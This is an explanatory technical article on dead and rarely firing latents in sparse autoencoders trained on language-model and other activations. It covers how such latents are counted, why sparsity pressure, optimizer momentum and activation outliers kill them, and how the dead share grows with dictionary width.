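# Dead and rarely firing latents in sparse autoencoders

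## What are dead and rarely firing latents, and how are they counted?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that a person can understand. Each part has its own hidden unit, which researchers call a latent (many papers say "feature" or "neuron"). Ideally, a latent responds to one recognisable concept, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge, and is zero on everything else. Many latents fall short of this. Some are zero on every input in a long test, and researchers call these dead. Others fire, meaning that they take a nonzero value, only rarely, perhaps once in ten million tokens. A token is the word or piece of a word that a language model reads at one step.

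The share of dead latents can be large. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. About 2% of latents were dead in the SAE with one million latents, 35% in the one with four million and 65% in the one with 34 million. How much of a loss this is depends on the definition of "dead", which is not fully settled.

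### Why one neuron responds to several concepts

Interpreting a language model one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron tends to respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is superposition. Under this hypothesis, a network represents each concept as a direction in its activation space, and it has more of these directions than neurons. An $n$-dimensional space can hold only $n$ directions at exact right angles to one another, but it can hold many more at nearly right angles. Because the angles are not exact, an active concept also produces small activations along the directions of some other concepts, which is called interference.

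Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training a small network to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the concepts were rare, it packed all five into the same two dimensions. Rare concepts seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere, and a nonlinearity can filter out much of the remaining noise. If superposition is right, the concepts that a network packs together are mostly ones that few inputs contain.

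Dictionary learning tries to undo the crowding. It assumes that every activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ is roughly a weighted sum of directions,

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i ,$$

where $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset, the directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ form the dictionary, and nearly all the weights $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ are zero for any one input. On its face the problem has no unique answer, since there are more weights to find than numbers in $\mathbf{x}$. Only the demand for sparsity narrows it down. Bricken and colleagues, who had 512 neurons to work with and dictionaries of up to 131,072 directions, deliberately chose a fairly weak method, the sparse autoencoder. Part of their reason was a worry that a stronger algorithm might recover structure which the network itself has no means of using.

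### The autoencoder and its three kinds of sparsity

An SAE has one hidden layer, much wider than its input. In the version that Bricken and colleagues trained, the encoder computes the latents and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})+\mathbf{b}_d .$$

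For each latent, the encoder subtracts the bias $\mathbf{b}_d$ from the activation $\mathbf{x}$, takes the dot product of the result with the latent's row of $W_e$, and adds the latent's own bias to get its pre-activation. The ReLU function then sets negative pre-activations to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The decoder multiplies each remaining value by that latent's column of $W_d$, which is its dictionary direction, and adds everything up to get the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. The reconstruction residual is the difference $\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$.

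Nothing so far forces the latents to be sparse. Bricken and colleagues got sparsity from the training loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_1 ,$$

whose second term, the L1 penalty, charges for the sum of all latent values. A larger $\lambda$ buys fewer active latents at the cost of a worse reconstruction. The penalty is a blunt tool, because it charges for the size of a value as well as for its presence, and so it shrinks every active latent toward zero.

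In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI dropped the penalty and trained on reconstruction error alone. Their TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each input and sets the rest to zero. The average number of latents active on one token, called L0, is therefore $k$, and researchers don't have to tune $\lambda$ to set it.

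In a JumpReLU autoencoder, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced, every latent learns a threshold of its own. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) writes the rule for a pre-activation $z$ and threshold $\theta$ as

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z \cdot H(z-\theta),$$

where $H$ is a step function, equal to one above zero and to zero below it. A value that clears the threshold passes through at full size, which avoids the shrinkage. The loss charges $\lambda$ for each active latent, whatever its value. A step function has no useful slope to train on, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues substituted an approximate gradient for the true one.

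Why a latent never fires depends on which of these designs is used. A ReLU latent never fires if its pre-activation never rises above zero, and a JumpReLU latent never fires if its pre-activation never exceeds its threshold. In a TopK autoencoder, a latent can have a positive pre-activation on every input and still never fire, because $k$ other latents always have higher pre-activations. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) count such latents separately from those whose pre-activation is always negative.

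### Density, and how to read the histogram

The density of a latent is the fraction of tokens on which it has a nonzero value. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens Bricken and colleagues trained on, so a latent that fired on all of it and on nothing else would have a density of about $10^{-3}$. Most of the latents they studied had densities between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-6}$.

Some latents fire far more often. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls a latent "dense" if it fires on more than 10% of tokens, and *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports one latent active on 99.3% of the sampled positions.

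Low densities are not in themselves a sign of trouble. The densities of all the latents in a dictionary add up to L0, so the average density is L0 divided by the number of latents. Widening a dictionary while holding L0 fixed therefore makes its latents fire less often on average, whatever they stand for. Templeton and colleagues had fewer than 300 latents active on a typical token, so the average density was at most about $3 \times 10^{-4}$ in their smallest SAE and $9 \times 10^{-6}$ in their largest.

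Densities span many powers of ten, so researchers plot them in a histogram with a logarithmic density axis. On a linear axis, nearly all the latents would fall in the first bar. Dead latents have a density of zero, which has no logarithm, so they don't appear in the plot and their number has to be reported separately. The lowest density the plot can show depends on the sample size, because a latent that fires once in $N$ tokens has a density of $1/N$. The radiology study used 500,000 positions, which puts this limit at $2 \times 10^{-6}$. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* measured some of its densities on 100 million tokens, which lowers the limit to $10^{-8}$.

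Bricken and colleagues used this histogram as a quick check on whether a training run had gone well, because they had found no equivalent of test loss for dictionaries. They had tried scoring each run by the total information in the autoencoder and the data together, but the score did not generally track sparsity or how interpretable the latents seemed. For example, a run with hundreds of latents active per token could score better than a much sparser one. Reading latents by hand was more trustworthy but slower than making a histogram, which only requires counting how often each latent fires.

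One way to assess a dictionary is to look at the number of latents recovered and the lowest density among them. The reasoning is that a language model probably contains concepts at a wide range of densities, and an autoencoder has more trouble finding the rarer ones because they appear less often in its training data. On this view, a dictionary whose latents extend to lower densities has found more of the model's concepts.

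The check only works if the latents on the left of the histogram mean something, and often they did not. Many of the histograms had two peaks, one near $10^{-5}$ and one near $10^{-7}$. Bricken and colleagues could interpret almost all the latents in the peak near $10^{-5}$ but almost none in the other, which they named the ultralow-density cluster and considered an artifact of training. The useful number was therefore the number of latents in the peak near $10^{-5}$. They call the evidence for this anecdotal, and it comes from a one-layer transformer. They also say there was much about the density distribution they did not understand.

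Templeton and colleagues later relied on the training loss instead, because they found that dictionaries with a low loss also tended to have fewer dead latents. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) still lists the dead-latent rate as an indicator of whether the trained SAE uses its whole dictionary.

### How long a silence counts as death?

Every working definition of "dead" names a window, and the windows differ by a factor of about a thousand.

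Bricken and colleagues called a latent dead if it had not fired in the previous 12,500 training steps. Each step used 8,192 activation vectors, so the window covered about 102 million vectors. A few months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) used 2 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues used a sample of 10 million tokens at the end of training, and Gao and colleagues adopted the same figure. Simon and colleagues used 256,000 examples during training and 100,000 held-out examples afterwards.

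A threshold in steps is hard to compare with one in tokens unless the batch size is known. At the batch size Gao and colleagues used, 131,072 tokens, their threshold of 10 million tokens is about 76 steps, while 12,500 steps would be 1.6 billion tokens. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) sets its threshold at 100 steps for the language model GPT-2 and 1,000 steps for another, Mistral.

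*Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which applies SAEs to medical search, counts a latent as dead if it doesn't fire during a whole epoch, or one full pass through the training data. An epoch covers every training example, but its length varies with the corpus, and a latent that never fires during it might still fire on text from elsewhere. Definitions of firing also vary. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* allows a cutoff slightly above zero, so that a latent that fires only very faintly also counts as dead.

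Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the label has two uses. During training, it identifies the latents that a remedy such as resampling or an auxiliary loss should act on. Mislabeling a rare latent as dead at this stage does little harm beyond some unneeded interference with it, so a short window may be sensible. After training, the label is used to measure how many latents are dead, and the same mistake inflates the published percentage. If two papers report "7% dead" and "35% dead" from different windows, those figures don't measure the same quantity.

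### What a silence can hide

The size of the possible mistake is easy to work out. Suppose that a finished latent fires on any given token with probability $p$, independently of the other tokens. The probability that it stays silent on all of $N$ tokens is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN},$$

where $pN$ is the number of times one would expect it to fire. With $N$ at 10 million, a latent of density $10^{-7}$ should fire once on average, and it has a 37% chance of not firing at all. At a density of $10^{-8}$ the chance of silence is 90%. Both latents are alive, and a 10-million-token test will often pronounce them dead.

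The next table gives the same probability for the windows that researchers have used.

| Window | Used by | Silent at density $10^{-6}$ | Silent at density $10^{-7}$ | Silent at density $10^{-8}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Simon and colleagues | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 2 million | Anthropic | 14% | 82% | 98% |
| 10 million | Templeton and colleagues, Gao and colleagues | under 0.01% | 37% | 90% |
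| 102 million | Bricken and colleagues | practically never | under 0.01% | 36% |

A latent that fires once in ten million tokens is thus probably dead by the 2024 *Circuits Updates* standard and almost certainly alive by the standard of *Towards Monosemanticity*, with no change in the latent. (For windows during training the figures are only a guide, since the weights move and the density moves with them.)

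The same formula gives an upper bound on the density of a latent that never fires in $N$ tokens. A latent with a density above $3/N$ would have had at least a 95% chance of firing, so if a latent doesn't fire over 10 million tokens, that is good evidence that its density is below $3 \times 10^{-7}$, but not that its density is zero. The largest SAE of Templeton and colleagues had roughly 22 million dead latents, and the test limits how often each of them fires without showing how many never fire. Lowering the bound to $10^{-8}$ would take 300 million tokens.

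The number of live latents mislabeled as dead depends on how many very rare latents the dictionary contains, which cannot be determined from the count of dead latents. If a dictionary had 1,000 latents that can never fire and 1,000 with a density of $10^{-8}$, a test on 10 million tokens would label about 1,900 of them dead, and nearly half of those labels would be wrong. If it had only ten of the rare latents, 99% of the labels would be right.

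The limited evidence from real and synthetic dictionaries is mixed. Simon and colleagues found that their dead rates level off at around 100,000 examples for language, vision and biological models. If their dictionaries had contained many latents of intermediate rarity, the rates should have kept falling as the sample grew. But a plateau cannot rule out latents that fire too rarely to appear in the largest sample. These dictionaries also had 8,192 latents by default, so it would be risky to apply the result to dictionaries with millions.

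Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) observed this mislabelling in *SynthSAEBench*. They trained SAEs on artificial activations built from known concepts and counted dead latents over a million samples. In the SAEs with the fewest active latents per sample, many of the latents counted as dead did fire occasionally, but far less often than once per million samples.

The same experiment also shows that a latent can be alive without being useful. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set the lowest base firing probability of any concept in their data at 5 in 10,000, so even the rarest should have occurred about 500 times in a million samples. A latent that fires less than once in a million samples therefore cannot reliably detect any of them. They interpret these latents as a sign that training had settled into a poor solution. Bricken and colleagues similarly note that their long window left some "de facto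 dead" latents out of the dead count. With more training steps, more of the latents in the ultralow-density cluster stopped firing. A shorter window would count more of these latents as dead, but it would also miscount some live ones.

The table assumes that tokens are independent, so it understates the chance that a latent never fires in a sample. Tokens in the same document tend to share a topic, which makes a latent's firings cluster. Bricken and colleagues found a latent that fires on DNA sequences, long strings of the letters A, C, G and T. A latent like that may fire dozens of times in one genetics paper and then not at all for thousands of documents. If a latent with density $p$ fires in bursts of $m$ tokens on average, then $N$ tokens of running text contain only about $pN/m$ bursts, and the probability that it never fires rises to roughly $e^{-pN/m}$. For a density of $10^{-7}$,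 a sample of 10 million tokens and bursts of ten tokens, that probability rises from 37% to 90%.

Bricken and colleagues took 250 tokens from each of 40 million contexts and shuffled them together. A window of 102 million tokens therefore held only two or three from a typical context, so the simple formula should be close to right. If a test instead uses 10 million tokens from whole documents of a thousand tokens each, it covers only 10,000 documents, and a concept found in one document out of 50,000 will most likely be missing.

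A count of silent or nearly silent latents therefore can't show whether they are wasted capacity or working detectors whose inputs have not yet come up. *Circuits Updates* describes dead latents as using computation without bringing any benefit. If so, the remedy is to revive them or use a smaller dictionary. But Bricken and colleagues kept finding rarer latents as they enlarged their dictionaries, and concluded that even a one-layer model contained more concepts than they had found. A latent for one of those concepts would be silent through almost any test of ordinary length.

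## Why does a latent stop firing, and why does it rarely recover?

Training can change a latent only when it fires. Any pressure that makes it fire less can therefore leave it with no input that activates it, and training then can't restore it. This pressure comes from the L1 penalty in a ReLU autoencoder and from competition with other latents in a TopK autoencoder.

### When firing pays under an L1 penalty

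Take a single token, and let $\mathbf{r}$ be the part of its activation that the other latents leave unexplained. Suppose that one more latent, whose direction $\mathbf{d}$ has length one, fires with value $f$. The loss on this token is then

$$\|\mathbf{r}-f\mathbf{d}\|^2+\lambda f \;=\; \|\mathbf{r}\|^2-\big(2\,\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{r}-\lambda\big)f+f^2 .$$

With the latent at zero, the loss is $\|\mathbf{r}\|^2$. A small positive $f$ improves on that only if

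$$2\,\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{r}>\lambda ,$$

so the latent's direction has to overlap the unexplained part by more than $\lambda/2$. If it does, the best value is $f=\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{r}-\lambda/2$, which is too small by exactly $\lambda/2$. (This is the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes in every active latent.) If it doesn't, any positive value makes the loss worse.

In a space of 512 dimensions with $\lambda=0.2$, only about 1% of random directions pass this test. The overlap between a random unit direction and a vector of length one has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{512}\approx 0.044$. Firing requires an overlap of 0.1, which is 2.26 standard deviations above zero.

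The test also gets harder during training, because the other latents improve and $\mathbf{r}$ shrinks. If the length of $\mathbf{r}$ halves to 0.5, the required overlap becomes 4.5 standard deviations, and about three in a million random directions pass. Below a length of 0.1, no direction can pass, because a direction's overlap with a vector can't exceed the vector's length. If a latent is slow to reach a useful direction, the others may already explain most of what it could have contributed.

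The settings that Templeton and colleagues used for Claude 3 Sonnet give similar odds. They scaled the activations so that the average squared length equals the number of dimensions, and they set $\lambda$ to 5. On a typical token a random direction then overlaps the whole activation by about 1, whatever the number of dimensions, and it needs 2.5. About 0.6% of random directions pass before the SAE has rebuilt anything. Each finished SAE explained at least 65% of the variance, and with that much explained, only about one random direction in 80,000 would pass. (Values of $\lambda$ don't carry over between papers. Bricken and colleagues, for example, average the squared error over the 512 neurons instead of summing it, so the same $\lambda$ weighs 512 times as much in their loss.)

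The explanation so far covers a single token, and a latent that stops firing on one token may still fire on another. A latent dies because all tokens share the same encoder weights. A new latent typically fires on about half of all tokens, and on nearly all of those, firing increases the loss, so each such token pushes the latent's pre-activation down. The few tokens on which firing reduces the loss push it up. The latent survives if its encoder learns to respond to those few before the downward pushes take its pre-activation below zero on every token.

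### Why a dead latent stays dead

Write the pre-activation of latent $i$ as $z_i=\mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+b_i$, where $\mathbf{w}_i$ is its row of the encoder. By the chain rule, the gradient that reaches this row is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\mathbf{w}_i}=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial f_i}\cdot\mathbf{1}[z_i>0]\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d).$$

The middle factor is one if the pre-activation $z_i$ is positive and zero otherwise, so if $z_i$ is negative on every token, the gradient is always zero. The latent's bias $b_i$ gets no gradient for the same reason, and its decoder direction gets none because that gradient is proportional to $f_i$, which is also zero. The latent's weights therefore stay fixed, however badly the SAE reconstructs its inputs. *A note on ghost grads*, an undated technical note, gives the same argument and concludes that dead latents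 generally do not come back.

A dead latent can recover only if something other than its own weights changes. One candidate is the bias $\mathbf{b}_d$, which all latents share and which keeps changing as long as some latents are live. Any change in it shifts every pre-activation, including those of dead latents. Simon and colleagues tested the bias's effect using artificial activations that leave most latents dead from the start. When they froze the bias, the latents whose pre-activations were negative on every input did not change at all during the run. When they trained it, the number of such latents fell slowly over two million steps but did not reach zero.

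Some designs lack this means of recovery. The encoder that Templeton and colleagues used for Claude 3 Sonnet subtracts no shared bias from its input, so a latent that was silent on everything in its training data had little chance of recovering unless an unfamiliar token happened to activate it.

### Losing the competition under TopK

Under TopK, a latent can also die by being outranked on every input. Suppose that $k$ is 2 and that latents A and B have pre-activations between 4 and 6 on every token, while those of latent C lie between 1 and 3. C is never in the top two, so TopK always sets it to zero, which blocks its gradient just as a ReLU does for negative inputs. C's direction might even reduce the error more than B's would, but TopK ranks latents only by pre-activation.

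C can recover without any change to its own weights if A or B shrinks enough. In the experiments of Simon and colleagues, outranked latents returned fairly quickly, within about 200,000 steps, whether or not the bias could change. But the shrinking also pushed some live latents below zero on every input, so they died in the more lasting way. In the setting where the mean activation was 20 times as large as its variation, these new deaths offset about half of the revivals.

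### Which training choices raise the death rate?

Bricken and colleagues list several factors that appear to affect the number of dead latents: too high a learning rate, too small a batch, redundant data, too many training steps and the choice of optimizer. People who train SAEs still find this list useful, but it is based on "intuition and anecdotal evidence" rather than rigorous ablations, which are experiments that change one component at a time. The changes to their method had accumulated during the project and could interact. Later work has tested some of these factors, along with the strength of the sparsity pressure.

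**Strong sparsity pressure** is the best-supported cause. Simon and colleagues trained a ReLU autoencoder on activations from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, using four values of the L1 coefficient. No latents were dead at the start, but about 80% died at the highest value.

In TopK autoencoders, a smaller $k$ also leaves more latents dead. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the output of an attention layer in Llama-3.1-8B, using three random seeds per setting. Cutting $k$ from 80 to 40 raised the share of dead latents from 19% to 62%.

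An auxiliary loss that revives dead latents weakens this effect but doesn't always remove it. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained autoencoders with such a loss on the weather model GraphCast, varying $k$ from 16 to 256. Dead latents took much longer to revive in the sparser autoencoders, especially the wide ones, and in some of these they never all revived. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found more dead latents at 15 active latents per sample in two TopK variants trained with an auxiliary loss.

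Most SAEs train with the Adam optimizer, which keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. Each step is the first average divided by the square root of the second, times the learning rate. These averages persist after a latent stops firing. With the common settings, which Wang and colleagues also used, the first average keeps 90% of its value from one step to the next, so a latent that has just dropped below zero keeps falling for about ten more steps.

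The opposite problem arises if the latent fires again after a long silence, because both of Adam's running averages have decayed to almost nothing. A single new gradient then produces a first step of about three times the learning rate, and the remaining momentum brings the total movement to about 30 times the learning rate. If firing increased the loss on that token, these updates may push the latent's pre-activation far below zero.

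*Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* (2023) called this problem stale momentum. It studied networks trained on images, not SAEs, and found that Adam kept updating neurons that no training or validation image activated. Wang and colleagues later tested SparseAdam as a remedy on SAEs with one million latents. SparseAdam updates a weight and its averages only when the weight's gradient is nonzero. Starting from the same initialisation, which was fitted to the data, many latents were dead with Adam but fewer than 1% were with SparseAdam. They tuned the learning rate separately for each optimizer, so this is reasonably good evidence that stale momentum matters at large widths.

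**Learning rate.** A high learning rate can kill latents by changing their weights too much in one step. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, so at a rate of $10^{-3}$, one step can shift the pre-activation by up to about 0.5 for an input with 512 entries of size one. That may be enough to push a latent's pre-activation below zero on every input.

The measurements are less clear. In a sweep by Bricken and colleagues, lower learning rates, given enough steps, led to a lower loss and more latents in the interpretable part of the density histogram. This supports low rates, but it isn't a direct measurement of death. Simon and colleagues write that on artificial data the learning rate alone took the dead share from near zero to over 90%, with or without their preprocessing. But the caption of the figure they cite reports under 6% dead at every rate across a hundredfold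 range after they subtracted the mean activation, and over 84% dead at every rate but the highest without that step. The text and the caption can't both be right, so the claim about learning rate needs a cleaner test.

The claim that **small batches and redundant data** stop latents from firing rests on the experience of Bricken and colleagues, though simple arithmetic makes it plausible. Suppose a latent reduces the loss by firing on only one token in 10,000. A batch of 8,192 tokens, the size they used, contains no such token 44% of the time, and whenever the latent fires in one of those batches, the loss pushes its activation down. A batch of 131,072 tokens nearly always contains several such tokens.

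Bricken and colleagues use "redundant data" to mean too many tokens from the same context, or repeated passes over the same dataset. Tokens from one document resemble each other, so a batch drawn from few documents has less variety than its size suggests and should behave like a smaller one. It is harder to say why repeated passes would kill latents. They report only that sampling without repetition was important for the best results.

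Longer training kills more latents if dead ones can't revive. If each live latent had a one-in-a-million chance of dying at each step, about 10% would be dead after 100,000 steps and 63% after a million. This fits what Bricken and colleagues saw in their ultralow-density cluster, where longer training silenced more latents. But MacMillan and Ouellette saw the share of live latents rise during training with an auxiliary loss, and in the artificial data of Simon and colleagues, many latents that were dead at the start revived later. The effect of long training therefore depends on whether latents die faster than they revive.

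### How the dead share grows with width

For Claude 3 Sonnet, the dead share rose steeply with the size of the dictionary, and so did the number of live latents.

| Latents in the SAE | Dead | Live latents, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest SAE therefore had about four times as many live latents as the middle one, although it was eight times as wide. The extra width added 29 million latents, of which about 9 million were live.

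This is not a controlled comparison of widths, because Templeton and colleagues used a scaling-law analysis to choose the number of training steps for the largest SAE and adjusted the learning rate to the size of the run. In that analysis, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps, so following it gives larger dictionaries fewer steps per latent. Some of the latents counted as dead may also have been rare ones whose firing the test missed.

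Wang and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison. They trained SAEs of three widths at three levels of sparsity on Llama-3.1-8B, using 800 million tokens for each. The next table shows the share of dead latents for the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output.

| Layer | L0 | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 32 | 27.0% | 45.7% | 61.3% |
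| 15 | 64 | 1.7% | 8.0% | 18.8% |
| 15 | 128 | 0.07% | 0.12% | 0.44% |
| 23 | 32 | 0.13% | 0.26% | 1.35% |
| 23 | 64 | 0.15% | 0.09% | 0.08% |
| 23 | 128 | 0.14% | 0.09% | 0.07% |

At layer 15, width matters a great deal when the SAE is sparse, but hardly at all otherwise. At layer 23, it has almost no effect except in the sparsest setting. Increasing width seems mainly to worsen an existing problem rather than create one.

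Competition for the $k$ active places explains part of this. When the dictionary grows and $k$ stays the same, each latent has to outrank more of the other latents. If pre-activations follow a normal distribution, a latent's pre-activation must be about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean to rank in the top 32 of 16,384, and about 3.3 to rank in the top 32 of 65,536. A wider dictionary has an equivalent effect under an L1 penalty, because it leaves a smaller residual and fewer directions then pass the survival test.

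*ELROND* (2026), which applies SAEs to an image-generating diffusion model, extends the comparison to a 32-fold range of widths at $k=32$. As the dictionary grew from 2,048 to 65,536 latents, the share that fired at least once fell from 73% to 14%. The number of live latents still rose from 1,497 to 9,228, but the last doubling added 32,768 latents and only about 2,700 live ones. *ELROND* concludes that extra capacity mostly goes unused, and keeps the smallest dictionary. However, the SAEs were trained on only 50,000 examples, fewer than the largest dictionary has latents, so the falling share may reflect a shortage of data more than the increase in width.

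In both *ELROND* and the sparsest layer-15 runs of Wang and colleagues, each doubling of the dictionary multiplied the number of live latents by 1.4 to 1.5. The similarity is striking given how different the two models are, but the pattern isn't general, because at layer 23 nearly every added latent was live.

Large dictionaries can have few dead latents if training includes a remedy. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when they trained without one. Wang and colleagues trained a dictionary of one million latents on attention outputs, and 87% were dead with plain TopK training. Changing the initialisation and the optimizer reduced that to under 1%. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) also reports well under 1%, with either an auxiliary loss or a penalty that keeps directions at right angles. Its window for counting a latent as dead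 is short, about a million tokens, which makes the low figure more credible.

The share of dead latents is harder to compare across the dictionaries that most researchers download. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare five open collections, including Gemma Scope 2, Qwen-Scope and their own SAEs for the Qwen3 models. These dictionaries have 16,000 to 256,000 latents, far fewer than the 34 million in the largest Claude dictionary. The comparison table lists training data, layers and activation functions, but not the share of dead latents. He and colleagues evaluate their own SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions.

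An SAE's width is a poor predictor of its share of dead latents. Wang and colleagues found that 87% were dead in an SAE trained on attention outputs, compared with 2% in the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, though both SAEs had about a million latents. The two differed in both training method and the activations they were trained on. Wang and colleagues used the same method throughout their own experiments, and attention outputs always had a far higher dead share than the residual stream at the same layer.

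## Why do some models produce far more dead latents than others?

Much of the difference comes from the model's activations rather than the SAE. Simon and colleagues trained identical TopK autoencoders on models of language, images, proteins and DNA. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72% did on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. The share of dead latents can also vary widely between layers of the same model. In ESM3, a protein language model, over 80% of latents died in early layers and under 20% in later ones.

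In the layers with many dead latents, a few dimensions of the activation hold a large value that barely changes from token to token. *ProtFlow* (2025), which describes a model that generates protein sequences from the embeddings of the protein model ESM-2, also reports outliers whose very small variance interfered with training.

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) suggests that transformers grow such dimensions because they are useful for rescaling. Transformer layers usually divide each activation by its overall size before using it, so one very large entry shrinks all the others. It is still unclear why these entries are so much more extreme in some models than in others.

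### How a large mean settles a latent's fate

Suppose one dimension of the activation is close to 1,000 on every token, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A new latent starts with a random encoder row of length one and biases of zero. If its weight on the large dimension is 0.01, that dimension adds 10 to its pre-activation on every token. The other dimensions together move the pre-activation by only about 1 in either direction, so the latent fires on every token. If the weight is −0.01, the large dimension subtracts 10, and the latent never fires.

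The same split works for any activations. Let $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ be the mean activation over all tokens. The initial pre-activation of latent $i$ is then

$$z_i=\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}+\mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}).$$

The term $\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is a constant shift, fixed as soon as the latent gets its random weights. Only $\mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$ depends on the input. Simon and colleagues measure the balance between them by the outlier severity,

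$$\gamma=\frac{\|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|}{\|\boldsymbol{\sigma}\|},$$

where $\boldsymbol{\sigma}$ lists the standard deviation of each dimension across tokens. When $\gamma$ is large, the shift outweighs anything the input can do, and most latents are either always on or always off before training has taken a single step.

### From outlier severity to a death rate

In $d$ dimensions, the dot product of a random unit vector with a fixed vector is approximately normal, with mean zero and a standard deviation equal to the fixed vector's length divided by $\sqrt{d}$. The shift therefore has a standard deviation of $\|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|/\sqrt{d}$ across latents. For a typical latent, the input-dependent term has a standard deviation of $\|\boldsymbol{\sigma}\|/\sqrt{d}$ across tokens.

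A latent with a negative shift survives if the input-dependent term outweighs the shift on at least one token. Among $N$ tokens, the largest value of a normal variable is about $C$ standard deviations above its mean, where $C=\Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 100,000 tokens, $C$ is about 4.26. The latent is therefore dead if its shift is below $-C\|\boldsymbol{\sigma}\|/\sqrt{d}$. Dividing by the standard deviation of the shift gives the share of such latents:

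$$P(\text{dead by ReLU})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

The dimension $d$ has cancelled, so the formula treats AlphaFold3, with 384 dimensions, just like a model with 4,096.

The length of the test window also has little effect on latents with a large negative shift, although it matters a lot for rare latents. At $\gamma=15$, raising the sample size $N$ from 10,000 to a million lowers the predicted share only from 40% to 38%.

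In a TopK autoencoder, a latent must also rank among the top $k$ of $n$ on some token. When $\gamma$ is large, the shifts differ so much between latents that the input can hardly change the ranking, and nearly the same $k$ latents win on every token. The bar is then about $t_k=\Phi^{-1}(1-k/n)$ standard deviations of the shift, and the same reasoning gives

$$P(\text{dead by TopK})\approx\Phi\!\left(t_k-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

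This share includes the latents that are dead under ReLU, since a latent that is never positive also never reaches the higher threshold. With $k=64$ and $n=8{,}192$, $t_k$ is 2.42, and the formulas give the following rates.

| γ | Never above zero | Never in the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 3% (unreliable) |
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| No upper limit | 50% | 99.2% |

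At $\gamma=15$, only about 130 of the 8,192 latents ever fire. About 60% of the latents have positive pre-activations on some tokens but never rank high enough to fire.

The TopK formula is accurate only when $\gamma$ is above about 3. It calculates the selection threshold from the shifts alone, but the input-dependent term also spreads out the pre-activations on each token, which raises the threshold. At $\gamma=1$ the two terms are equally large, so the true threshold is about 1.4 times the formula's. With the true threshold, the same argument gives a dead share of roughly 20%, compared with 3% from the formula.

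### The test on 454 layers

On artificial activations, the share of dead latents rose steadily with $\gamma$, the ratio of the mean to the variation. The curves were the same whether Simon and colleagues enlarged the mean or shrank the variation, which is good evidence that the share depends on the ratio rather than on either quantity alone.

They then measured $\gamma$ and the initial share of dead latents at 454 layers of 19 real models. The rank correlation, which equals 1 when two quantities put the layers in the same order, was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK. They fitted no parameters to improve the match. Layers of the same model resemble each other, so this is weaker evidence than 454 separate models would give, but the relationship also holds within model families.

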